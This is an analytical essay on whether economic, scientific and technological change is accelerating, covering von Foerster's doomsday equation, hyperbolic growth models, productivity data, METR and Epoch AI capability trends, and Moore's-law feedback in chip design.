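The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7% over almost two thousand years. The formula reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, and the paper gives an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The paper's title gave the day as Friday the 13th. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

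That day has now passed. The margin of error is so wide that the date alone would not refute the formula until 2032, but the population figures already do. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 96 billion for the start of 2025, when there were about 8.2 billion.

For about a quarter of a century after world population growth began to slow, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was working very well. According to Roodman, growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, whereas under the formula it should have kept rising, to about 14% in 2020. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. It had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s, so the later slowdown took time to bring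 it below the prediction. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise finds that the formula worked until the 1990s.

The formula was bound to fail at some point. Shendruk calculates that it would have had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts the practical limit much earlier, since doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. The formula's doubling time fell below 20 years in the late 1980s.

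For most of history, better farming meant more food, which let more children survive, and the larger population came up with more ideas, some of which improved farming again. That feedback could make growth faster and faster. But as countries became richer, people began having fewer children even though they could afford more, so extra wealth no longer led to more people.

Von Foerster and colleagues had half expected something like this. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of keeping population constant by cutting the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that they never believed in their own doomsday. They were serious about technology, though, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and that people's great-great-grandchildren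 would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

The break of the 1960s may also explain why the economy stopped accelerating. World output had doubled faster and faster for thousands of years, but from around 1960 its doubling time stopped shrinking. If acceleration came from turning output into people and people into ideas, we would expect it to stop when the first of those links failed. Tractors and factories replaced much human labour but did not produce new ideas. Rich countries sent more people into research, which helped for a while, but they could not keep doubling the share of their people who did it.

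Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same fall in birth rates to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though growth in world output has accelerated enormously over the past 10,000. Growth could accelerate while more output led to more people as well as more machinery and knowledge. Once birth rates fell, more output no longer led to more people, so growth could not keep accelerating unless something else, such as AI, did the research those additional people would have done.

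This explanation is incomplete, because the constant growth in the leading economies began in the 19th century, long before world population growth peaked. Birth rates fell earlier in those countries, but new ideas spread across borders, so the number of people thinking of them elsewhere should have mattered too.

### A hyperbola for three centuries

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) refits the population figures with data up to 2023 and finds that a single hyperbola does not describe all of history. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially and very slowly, multiplying by 2.7 about every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated gently, on a path that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700 it suddenly became about four times as fast as that path implied, and from then until 2000 it followed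 a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

This weakens von Foerster's case considerably, because a curve that began with coal and held for three hundred years could easily end when circumstances change again. It would seem close to a law if it had held for two thousand years, through the fall of Rome and the Black Death.

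Since 2000 population has fallen below even this shorter hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak by changing the formula to

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²).

Well before 2030, the 32² term makes little difference and the curve is nearly hyperbolic. Close to 2030, the term dominates and population levels off at a maximum of 8.23 billion. Yakovenko suggests that the curve bends at that point because growth cannot keep accelerating once its timescale is as short as a human life.

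His forecast already looks doubtful. The World Bank data he uses put population at 8.06 billion in 2023. If it has kept growing by about 70 million a year, it passed his maximum around the end of 2025. His formula is also symmetrical, so population has to fall as fast as it rose, reaching 5.8 billion in 2062. He chose the formula partly because physicists often treat infinities this way, but nothing about families requires births to fall as fast as they once rose. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko says that a delay of a decade or two would not affect his main findings. That is fair for his claim that hyperbolic growth has ended, but a delay would change his population figure for 2062.

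### One curve or several

Roodman, then working for Open Philanthropy, studied economic output instead of population because he thought it a better guide to how much people can invent. His figures run from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and rise from $1.6 billion a year to $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars. The first number is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, about enough to live on. Most people lived close to that level until 1800, so the early figures largely reflect population and provide little independent support for the hyperbola.

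He did have an economic reason to expect acceleration. In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each of the four, bringing each to six and output to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and would grow 49-fold in the third.

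Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however much anyone spends on it. Roodman thinks that assumption is hard to defend, since richer societies do more research. But the example assumes that new technology is no harder to produce when a lot of it already exists. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of his colleagues, argues that in the most plausible models new ideas get harder to find. Population then has to grow exponentially just to sustain ordinary exponential growth, and output accelerates only if higher output also increases population. These models are compatible with the lack of acceleration in leading economies since 1880.

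Roodman fitted a hyperbola-like curve to the data and added random shocks, to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. If the model starts from the output of 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527. If it starts from 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Without the shocks, the curve passes $500 trillion in 2037. Reaching that level would require the world economy to grow by an average of about 11% a year from 2019, compared with 3.7% between 2000 and 2019.

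Roodman also tested the curve by fitting it only to data before a given date and simulating what came next. If the model were correct, the real figures would fall randomly above and below the middle of the simulations. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the curve predicted, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. Roodman thinks the recent slowdown could be permanent, but it could also be a pause like earlier slowdowns, which ended in bursts of innovation.

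The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, instead models two million years of output as three separate stages of roughly steady exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew a few hundredfold in each stage, and growth was about a hundred times faster in each than in the one before. The long acceleration then comes from jumps between stages. The model fits both of the periods that Roodman's curve fits poorly, the surge of the 19th century and the steady growth since.

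Hanson's extrapolation is even more dramatic than Roodman's. If the industrial economy doubles every 15 years and the next stage is a hundred times faster, the economy will double in about eight weeks. Hanson's abstract suggests, "weakly", that within a century the doubling time could be a matter of days. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short announcement of the work, gives a doubling time of one month to four years, with the change coming within about 50 years. By the 2000 version, which Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* discusses, Hanson had settled on weeks. The range is so wide because there are only two past jumps to extrapolate from, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

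How much the economy grew in each past stage suggests a rough date for the next one. On Roodman's figures, world output in 2019 was about 100 times what it was in 1820. If industry grows the economy 200- to 400-fold before something replaces it, it has one or two doublings left after 2019. At the recent pace, a new stage would begin between the late 2030s and the late 2050s. This estimate relies on only two past examples and on an arbitrary choice of 1820 as the start of industrial growth.

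Roodman and Hanson can both put the boundary within about a generation, but people would experience the approach very differently. Roodman's curve implies that growth should already be rising, so each further decade at 3% or 4% is evidence against it. Hanson expects steady growth until the next stage begins, so decades of it are not evidence for or against his forecast. If he is right, the world could remain quite easy to forecast for years and then become unfamiliar within a few more.

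### What a good fit can establish

The shape of economic history does not settle which account is right. One participant in a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* pointed out that people often draw a curve and attribute every deviation to an error term, which lets any model fit, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. Roodman's tests are valuable because he specified how large the random shocks should be, so his model could fail, and it partly did.

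The early figures are also very uncertain, and the usual graphs make large errors hard to see. On a scale where output rises from billions to tens of trillions, an error of a factor of two is barely visible, though actually halving or doubling output would drastically change people's lives.

A formula can also fit the data well and still give absurd results outside their range. Von Foerster and colleagues ran theirs backwards until it gave a population of one, which put the first person 200 billion years ago, much earlier than any estimate of when the universe began. Roodman likewise accepts that output will not become infinite. New inventions take time to spread, and resources may run out. When he added natural resources to his simulated economy, output first exploded and then collapsed as people used the resources up. He takes the infinities as a sign that growth of this kind is unstable,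 and that something the model leaves out must eventually matter.

Population growth departed from the formula because parents chose to have fewer children. The formula's 7% error could not reflect that possibility, because for two thousand years there had been no sustained worldwide fall in birth rates to measure. Extrapolating economic growth to a singularity in the 2040s carries the same risk. Such a singularity requires some new way of turning wealth into more invention, as population growth once did, and the historical curves cannot show whether anyone will find one.

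## Whether technological change has been speeding up

Suppose one American woman sleeps from 1870 to 1950 and another sleeps from 1950 to 2026. They sleep for about the same time, so if the amount of change per year is rising (step 2 of the argument), the second woman's world should change more while she sleeps.

The first sleeper left a country where about half of all workers farmed, people without a railway nearby travelled by horse, and households had to carry their water indoors. She wakes to electric light, running water, refrigerators, cars, radio, airliners, antibiotics and atomic bombs. The share of babies who die before their first birthday has fallen from roughly one in six to about one in 34. The second sleeper wakes to a kitchen, a bathroom and a car that she mostly knows how to use. Computers, mobile phones and machines that can hold a conversation would astonish her, and so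 might the number of married women with jobs. But the first sleeper would probably find her first morning harder. American life expectancy rose by more than twenty years in the first period and by about eleven in the second.

The comparison gives a different result elsewhere. In China in 1950, life expectancy was in the mid-forties and few villages had electricity. Life expectancy there is now about 78, and most people live in cities. For the world as a whole, life expectancy was roughly 30 in 1870, 46 in 1950 and 73 in the 2020s, so it has risen more since 1950 than it did in the 80 years before.

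People can also disagree about what to compare. In a 2013 forum debate, *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, one participant held that human experience had not fundamentally changed since the Roman Empire. Another replied that income per person had since risen about twentyfold and arithmetic had become more than a trillion times cheaper, and asked what future change would count if those did not. A third suggested that they were talking about different things. For example, losing a child feels much as it always did, but far fewer parents now go through it.

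### Lists of milestones

The best-known evidence for acceleration avoids this problem by counting events. Kurzweil took lists of major milestones, from the first life to the personal computer, and plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. The points fall close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to a decade or so. When critics suspected him of choosing events that fitted, he plotted fifteen lists by different compilers together and got much the same line.

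In a 2002 paper, *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change*, the physicist Theodore Modis collected thirteen lists of events and grouped those that fell close together into 28 milestones. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. The shorter the gap after a milestone, the more complexity it must therefore have added, so the acceleration is partly built into the definition.

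Modis fitted two curves to these data. An exponential curve implied that milestones would keep coming faster. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, fitted better and implied that change had already reached its maximum rate and would now slow down. It also implied that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but 28 events are weak evidence for that.

Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he holds that a steeper curve takes over as each technology levels off, so the whole series keeps growing exponentially. Modis thinks the whole series levels off too, and *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) uses his argument against the singularity. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the milestones so far can't show which of them is right.

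The more serious objection, which also weakens Korotayev's curve, is that people list recent events in finer detail. Using fifteen lists does not help if all the compilers share this habit, and nearly all of them lived in the late twentieth century. Someone drawing the chart in 1900 would probably have included the telegraph, the telephone and the steam turbine as separate milestones, and concluded that change was about to become extremely fast. A fair test would compare lists made at different dates to see whether events are dropped as they become older.

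Lists of innovations have also been used to argue that innovation is declining. Lahoz-Beltra cites Jonathan Huebner, who made this argument in 2005. Huebner divided the number of important innovations in each period by the world's population and found a peak in 1873. But this measures how inventive the average person is. The population has grown more than fivefold since 1873, so the world could be changing much faster even if each person contributes less.

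### Whatever is rising fastest

Using a single quantity instead of a list has its own problem, because people usually choose one that has recently been rising quickly. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on coal, whose world output had been doubling about every ten years. According to Fisher and Severini, he later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output grew about tenfold between 1900 and 2020, but it would have grown about 4,000-fold if it had kept doubling every decade.

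In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues chose population, whose growth rate peaked eight years later. A plot of passenger travel speed from the same period would have risen from trains to propeller aircraft to jets, but airliners have flown no faster since, apart from Concorde. Writers on acceleration then turned to computer chips and now mostly discuss AI. Each choice was reasonable at the time, but together they show how someone could always find a quantity that was speeding up, even if the overall pace of change never altered.

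Hanson's *How Big Future Change?* describes the same selection effect in reverse. Many features of life have moved most of the way from one extreme to the other in the last few centuries. Most people have become able to read, for example, and the share living in cities has risen from a small percentage to more than half. These features cannot change by as much again unless they reverse. Hanson argues that the future could still bring as much change as the past, because the features that change most in one period will generally not be the ones that change most in the next, even if the overall rate is constant. He suggests testing this by taking whatever changed most between 500 and 1000 and measuring how much it changed between 1000 and 1500.

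The effect therefore weakens arguments for a slowdown as well as arguments for acceleration. Running water and refrigerators make the period from 1870 to 1950 look impressive partly because almost every American home has them now, and the improvement from first getting them can't be repeated.

### Output and everyday life

Economists at least measure every period by the same method. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon used the usual stand-in for technological progress, total factor productivity, which is the growth in output left after accounting for longer hours, better education and more machinery.

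| Period | Growth of US total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Efficiency doubles in about 37 years at the first rate, but takes more than a century to double at the average rate since 1970. Gordon attributes the fast period to inventions such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed nearly everything people did at home and at work. In his view, computers changed a narrower range of activities, mainly entertainment, communication and information, and the burst of growth they brought lasted only about ten years.

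One reply is that the official figures miss much of what computers provide, because people pay nothing for searches, maps and video calls. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004. Even generous estimates of the value of free digital services were far below that. Gordon adds that the figures for earlier decades also missed a lot, including most of the value of clean water and fewer child deaths. The slowdown could be an illusion only if statisticians were missing more now than they used to.

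Gordon's evidence covers only the United States, though that country was at or near the technological frontier throughout. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by roughly 3% a year in most decades since 1980, or somewhat more if poorer countries' output is valued at local prices. Its growth rate has therefore not risen for sixty years. World growth also includes a great deal of catching up, as in China, where hundreds of millions of people acquired technologies that Americans already had. This changed their lives, but it does not mean that new technologies were being invented any faster.

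The evidence is clearer that inventions now spread faster. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, while mobile phones took roughly fifteen years.

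This is good evidence that new technologies now reach countries around the world faster, but it has limits. A technology invented in 1973 has not existed long enough to have a lag of a hundred years, so recent inventions that are spreading slowly may be missing from the comparison. A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used there. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that although lags between rich and poor countries had narrowed, the gap in how intensively they used each technology had widened. And within rich countries, some technologies were already spreading quickly decades ago. The share of American homes with a television rose from about 9% in 1950 to 87% in 1960, which is at least as fast as the smartphone spread.

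### Science and invention

If inventions depend on new ideas, a change in the pace of science might show up before a change in the economy. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tested this in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023) by examining whether each of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents had replaced earlier work or merely added to it.

The CD index uses later citations to measure how disruptive a paper is. If later papers cite the new paper without citing the work it built on, it has probably made that work unnecessary. If they cite both, it has probably extended the earlier work. The index takes the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, subtracts the number that cite both it and its references, and divides by the number that cite either. If four later papers cite only the new paper, three cite both and three cite only the references,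 the index is (4 − 3) / 10, or 0.1. Scores range from −1 for a paper that only consolidates earlier work to 1 for a fully disruptive one.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by 92% to 100%, depending on the field. The average for patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010. But Park and his colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed about the same. The averages fell because the number of less disruptive ones grew enormously.

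For step 2, the number of breakthroughs matters more than the average. A steady supply of breakthroughs would imply change at a steady pace. Keeping the supply steady has taken many more researchers, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues also found when they measured research productivity.

Even the fall in the average may be largely an artefact of missing data. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper with no recorded references scores 1, because the database has no references that later papers could be counted as citing. Many older papers have no recorded references because whoever entered them left the list out. Their share of all papers has shrunk over time, which lowers the average. When Holst's team removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Park's team replied that the decline persists after statistical adjustments for missing references.

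Alexander Petersen and colleagues separately pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a new paper and something the new paper cited. This alone would lower the index, even if science worked just as it did before. Some decline may remain after all these corrections, but the original figures of over 90% are too unreliable to support much of a conclusion.

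### The length of task AI can complete

The evidence of acceleration is much better in AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's time horizon. Skilled professionals first attempt over a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the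 model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

When METR published the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was around 50 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that seemed much too low.

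From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled on average about every seven months. A constant doubling time is a steady trend on a logarithmic scale, so AI progress has accelerated only if the doubling time has shortened, and it has. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, calculates a rise of about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend.

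The post also argues that the slower pace would probably return in 2026 or 2027. Companies had begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. They could multiply this spending quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it becomes a large part, it can grow only about as fast as total spending.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

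The longest tasks are particularly hard to measure. Of the 31 tasks in the January revision that take at least eight hours, METR (2026) had human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra gives a wide 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at most of the tasks METR could set it. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

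Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ very little in difficulty for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed the easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the progress then was less impressive than it looked. The rise from 50 minutes to 12 hours came entirely after that stretch.

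### An index of many tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses a wider range of tests. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. This lets Epoch compare models that took different sets of tests, provided the sets overlap enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on this scale and GPT-5 about 150.

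The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without this ability at 6 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, and a year later Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the index's growth rate increased by 90% in April 2024, and that the growth rate of METR's horizon increased by 40% in October 2024. April was five months before the first reasoning models, so either the date is imprecise or something else also contributed.

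Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change of slope more carefully. It used the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each, Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data and compared their predictions for the next six months with what happened. It then added one more result, refitted the curves and repeated the test. This is a much fairer test than asking which curve best fits data already seen.

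Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not particularly trained their models for, but there was also too little early data to detect a change reliably.

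Two straight lines are evidence that progress sped up once. An argument for a rapidly approaching far future requires progress to keep speeding up, and the results on that are less clear, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted individual measures about as well as the two lines did. The units are also a problem, because points on the index, like IQ points, depend on the statistical model. Nobody can show that the step from 130 to 140 is the same size as the step from 140 to 150.

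More recent evidence suggests a second increase, at least at one company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR measured this with an internal version of Epoch's index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this speedup factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some further acceleration is likely, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it is closer to 10% or to a tripling.

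### AI outside the tests

Most of the tests behind METR's and Epoch's trends have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR therefore added longer tasks and tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at these tasks too. The best designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

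Companies' own records show a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of METR's horizon with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October. Slow growth challenges the trend more seriously than a low starting point would, since a horizon one thirty-third as long that doubled every four months would reach the projected length in under two years. However, the growth data cover only four or five months at one company.

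Epoch's staff tried six models on their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

Even a technology that works well can take years to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Gordon's figures show the gain arriving in 1994. A gain from AI could be similarly late. For the boundary to be one generation away, the yearly amount of change must double every seven to ten years. Progress in AI has sped up faster than that since 2024, but growth in world output has not sped up at anything near that rate, so step 2 holds for the world in general only if AI comes to drive a much larger share of the world's change.

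| Yardstick | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two sleepers | Slower in the United States, faster in much of the world | Nobody agrees how to score it |
| Milestone lists | Faster | Compilers list recent events in more detail |
| US productivity | Slower since 1970, with a brief recovery from 1994 | Misses free services and covers one country |
| World output | No faster in percentage terms since the 1960s | Mixes new technology with catching up |
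| Adoption lags | Shorter | Recent inventions have had no time to show long lags |
| Disruptiveness of papers and patents | Lower on average, with a steady number of breakthroughs | Missing references and longer reference lists distort the index |
| METR's time horizon | Faster since 2024 | Mostly tasks with checkable answers, and few human times for the longest |
| Epoch AI's index | About twice as fast since 2024 | Its points may not be equal steps in ability |

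## Feedback from electronics: computers that help build better computers

In 1971 Intel's engineers drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor, the 4004, by hand. It had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that chips calculate with. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip has 208 billion, too many for anyone to draw or check without computers. Chip design is the oldest and best-measured example of the feedback in step 3.

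Chip engineers now describe in code what a circuit should do. Design software converts the code into a network of logic gates, places and wires the gates, and simulates the result so that engineers can find mistakes before a factory makes anything. This takes a lot of computing, so faster chips let engineers simulate more of the design, compare more layouts and leave more decisions to the software. That helps them design a still faster chip, which the next team uses to run its own design software. Factories have a similar loop. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, notes in *transcending moores law* (2009) that engineers also use computers to write better programs for controlling manufacturing.

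Cheap computing also helps people outside the chip industry. Biologists search genomes, car makers simulate crashes, and researchers in different countries share data within seconds. Some of what they learn, about materials or optics for example, eventually improves electronics. This wider loop is hard to measure, but it seems much weaker. In *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on goals for computing research, Jim Gray wrote that hardware was doubling every 18 months while his field's research literature took five years to double. Papers are a poor measure of knowledge, but their number only doubled in the time hardware improved about tenfold, and some of the new papers must have come from additional researchers.

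### Has the growth rate of computing risen?

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, the version now called Moore's law. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that it is an observed trend, not a law of nature. The law describes exponential growth, so if it holds exactly, the feedback loop in chip design has kept chips improving but has not increased their percentage rate of improvement.

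Kurzweil thought the growth rate itself had risen. He wrote in 2001 that the computing a dollar could buy had doubled every three years in the early 20th century and every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and was by then doubling every year.

He also made a simple model of the loop. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. More knowledge gives better computers, so V = aW. Better computers help people learn faster, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth, so the doubling time in this model is constant even though nothing gets harder along the way.

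To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil added spending on computing, N, so that dW/dt = bNV. If N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, abN. The acceleration then comes from spending more every year, which can't continue once computing takes up a large share of the economy.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether computing had grown faster than exponentially. They tracked how densely people could store data, how fast they could send it and how fast they could calculate, each with and without adjusting for cost. Five of the six resulting series go back to the 19th century, and each includes only record-breaking technologies.

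Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter, λ. Growth is exponential if λ is zero and hyperbolic if λ is negative, in which case the doubling time shrinks every year by about 0.69 times the size of λ. If λ is −0.05, a doubling time of five years would shrink to about a year and a half over a century, and to zero about 44 years later. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so they could reject steady exponential growth.

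The alternatives fitted too similarly to settle which should replace it. After a penalty for the extra parameters, two exponentials joined together fitted slightly better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's double exponential fitted slightly worse than the hyperbola in four. The dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

Even if the acceleration was real, computer-aided design can't explain much of it. The series begin with punch cards, single cables and mechanical calculators. Nagy and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found a major break in the trend of computing speed around the Second World War, decades before engineers designed chips on computers. People replaced gears with vacuum tubes without help from earlier computers.

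Later data also count against an ever-shorter doubling time. In their textbook on computer architecture, John Hennessy and David Patterson put annual growth in single-processor speed at 52% from 1986 to 2003, 23% from then to 2011, 12% to 2015 and about 3.5% after that. Graphics processors, which do most AI work, have improved faster because they run many calculations side by side. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that calculations per second per dollar on these chips had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. On Kurzweil's trend, the doubling time should have been well under a year by then. AI chips have made extra gains by using less precise numbers, but going from 32 bits to 4 allows only three halvings.

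### Better tools and harder designs

Hanson raised the main objection to this feedback loop in a 1998 reply to Vinge. He observed that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because design tasks had become harder at the same time.

A loop accelerates if engineers' productivity grows by more than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose each doubling of chip density gives engineers tools that make them 20% more productive, and the number of engineers stays the same. The table shows how long each doubling would take, starting from two years, depending on how much harder each doubling is than the last.

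| Extra work for each new doubling | Years taken by four successive doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0, 1.8, 1.7, 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| 37% | 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0 |

The feedback is equally real in every row. In the last row, chips improve more and more slowly even though better chips keep making engineers more productive. The industry could still double density every two years, but it would need about 14% more engineers for each successive doubling.

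That 14% is close to what happened. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, defined as the growth rate that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers. For Moore's law, doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up research spending by chip companies and the makers of their equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers.

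"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to double chip density in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Since chip density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity had fallen 18-fold. The effective number of researchers had grown by about 7% a year, so each two-year doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

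The 18-fold figure already accounts for the help that engineers got from computers. A dollar of research spending counts the same whether it pays for an engineer with a slide rule or one with a supercomputer, so better tools should have raised measured productivity. Productivity fell anyway, which means the design problems became harder faster than the tools improved. Without the tools, the industry would have needed even more people.

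As a rough estimate from the same figures, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling of chip density would have taken about 14% longer than the one before. Density would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of about 21. Chips would have become about a thousand times denser, rather than the few million times that Moore's law implies, and the next doubling would have taken around eight years.

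Research has become less productive outside electronics too. Bloom and colleagues estimate that across the American economy, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while research productivity fell 41-fold. If the wider loop made researchers in general more productive, it did so too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

These estimates probably overstate the difficulty somewhat, because chip companies also spent research money on making chips cheaper, more energy-efficient and more varied, which doesn't count towards density. The estimates measure progress in percentages, which is right for this argument because people who expect the loop to accelerate progress expect doubling times to shrink. In absolute terms, though, an engineer in 2014 helped to add far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971.

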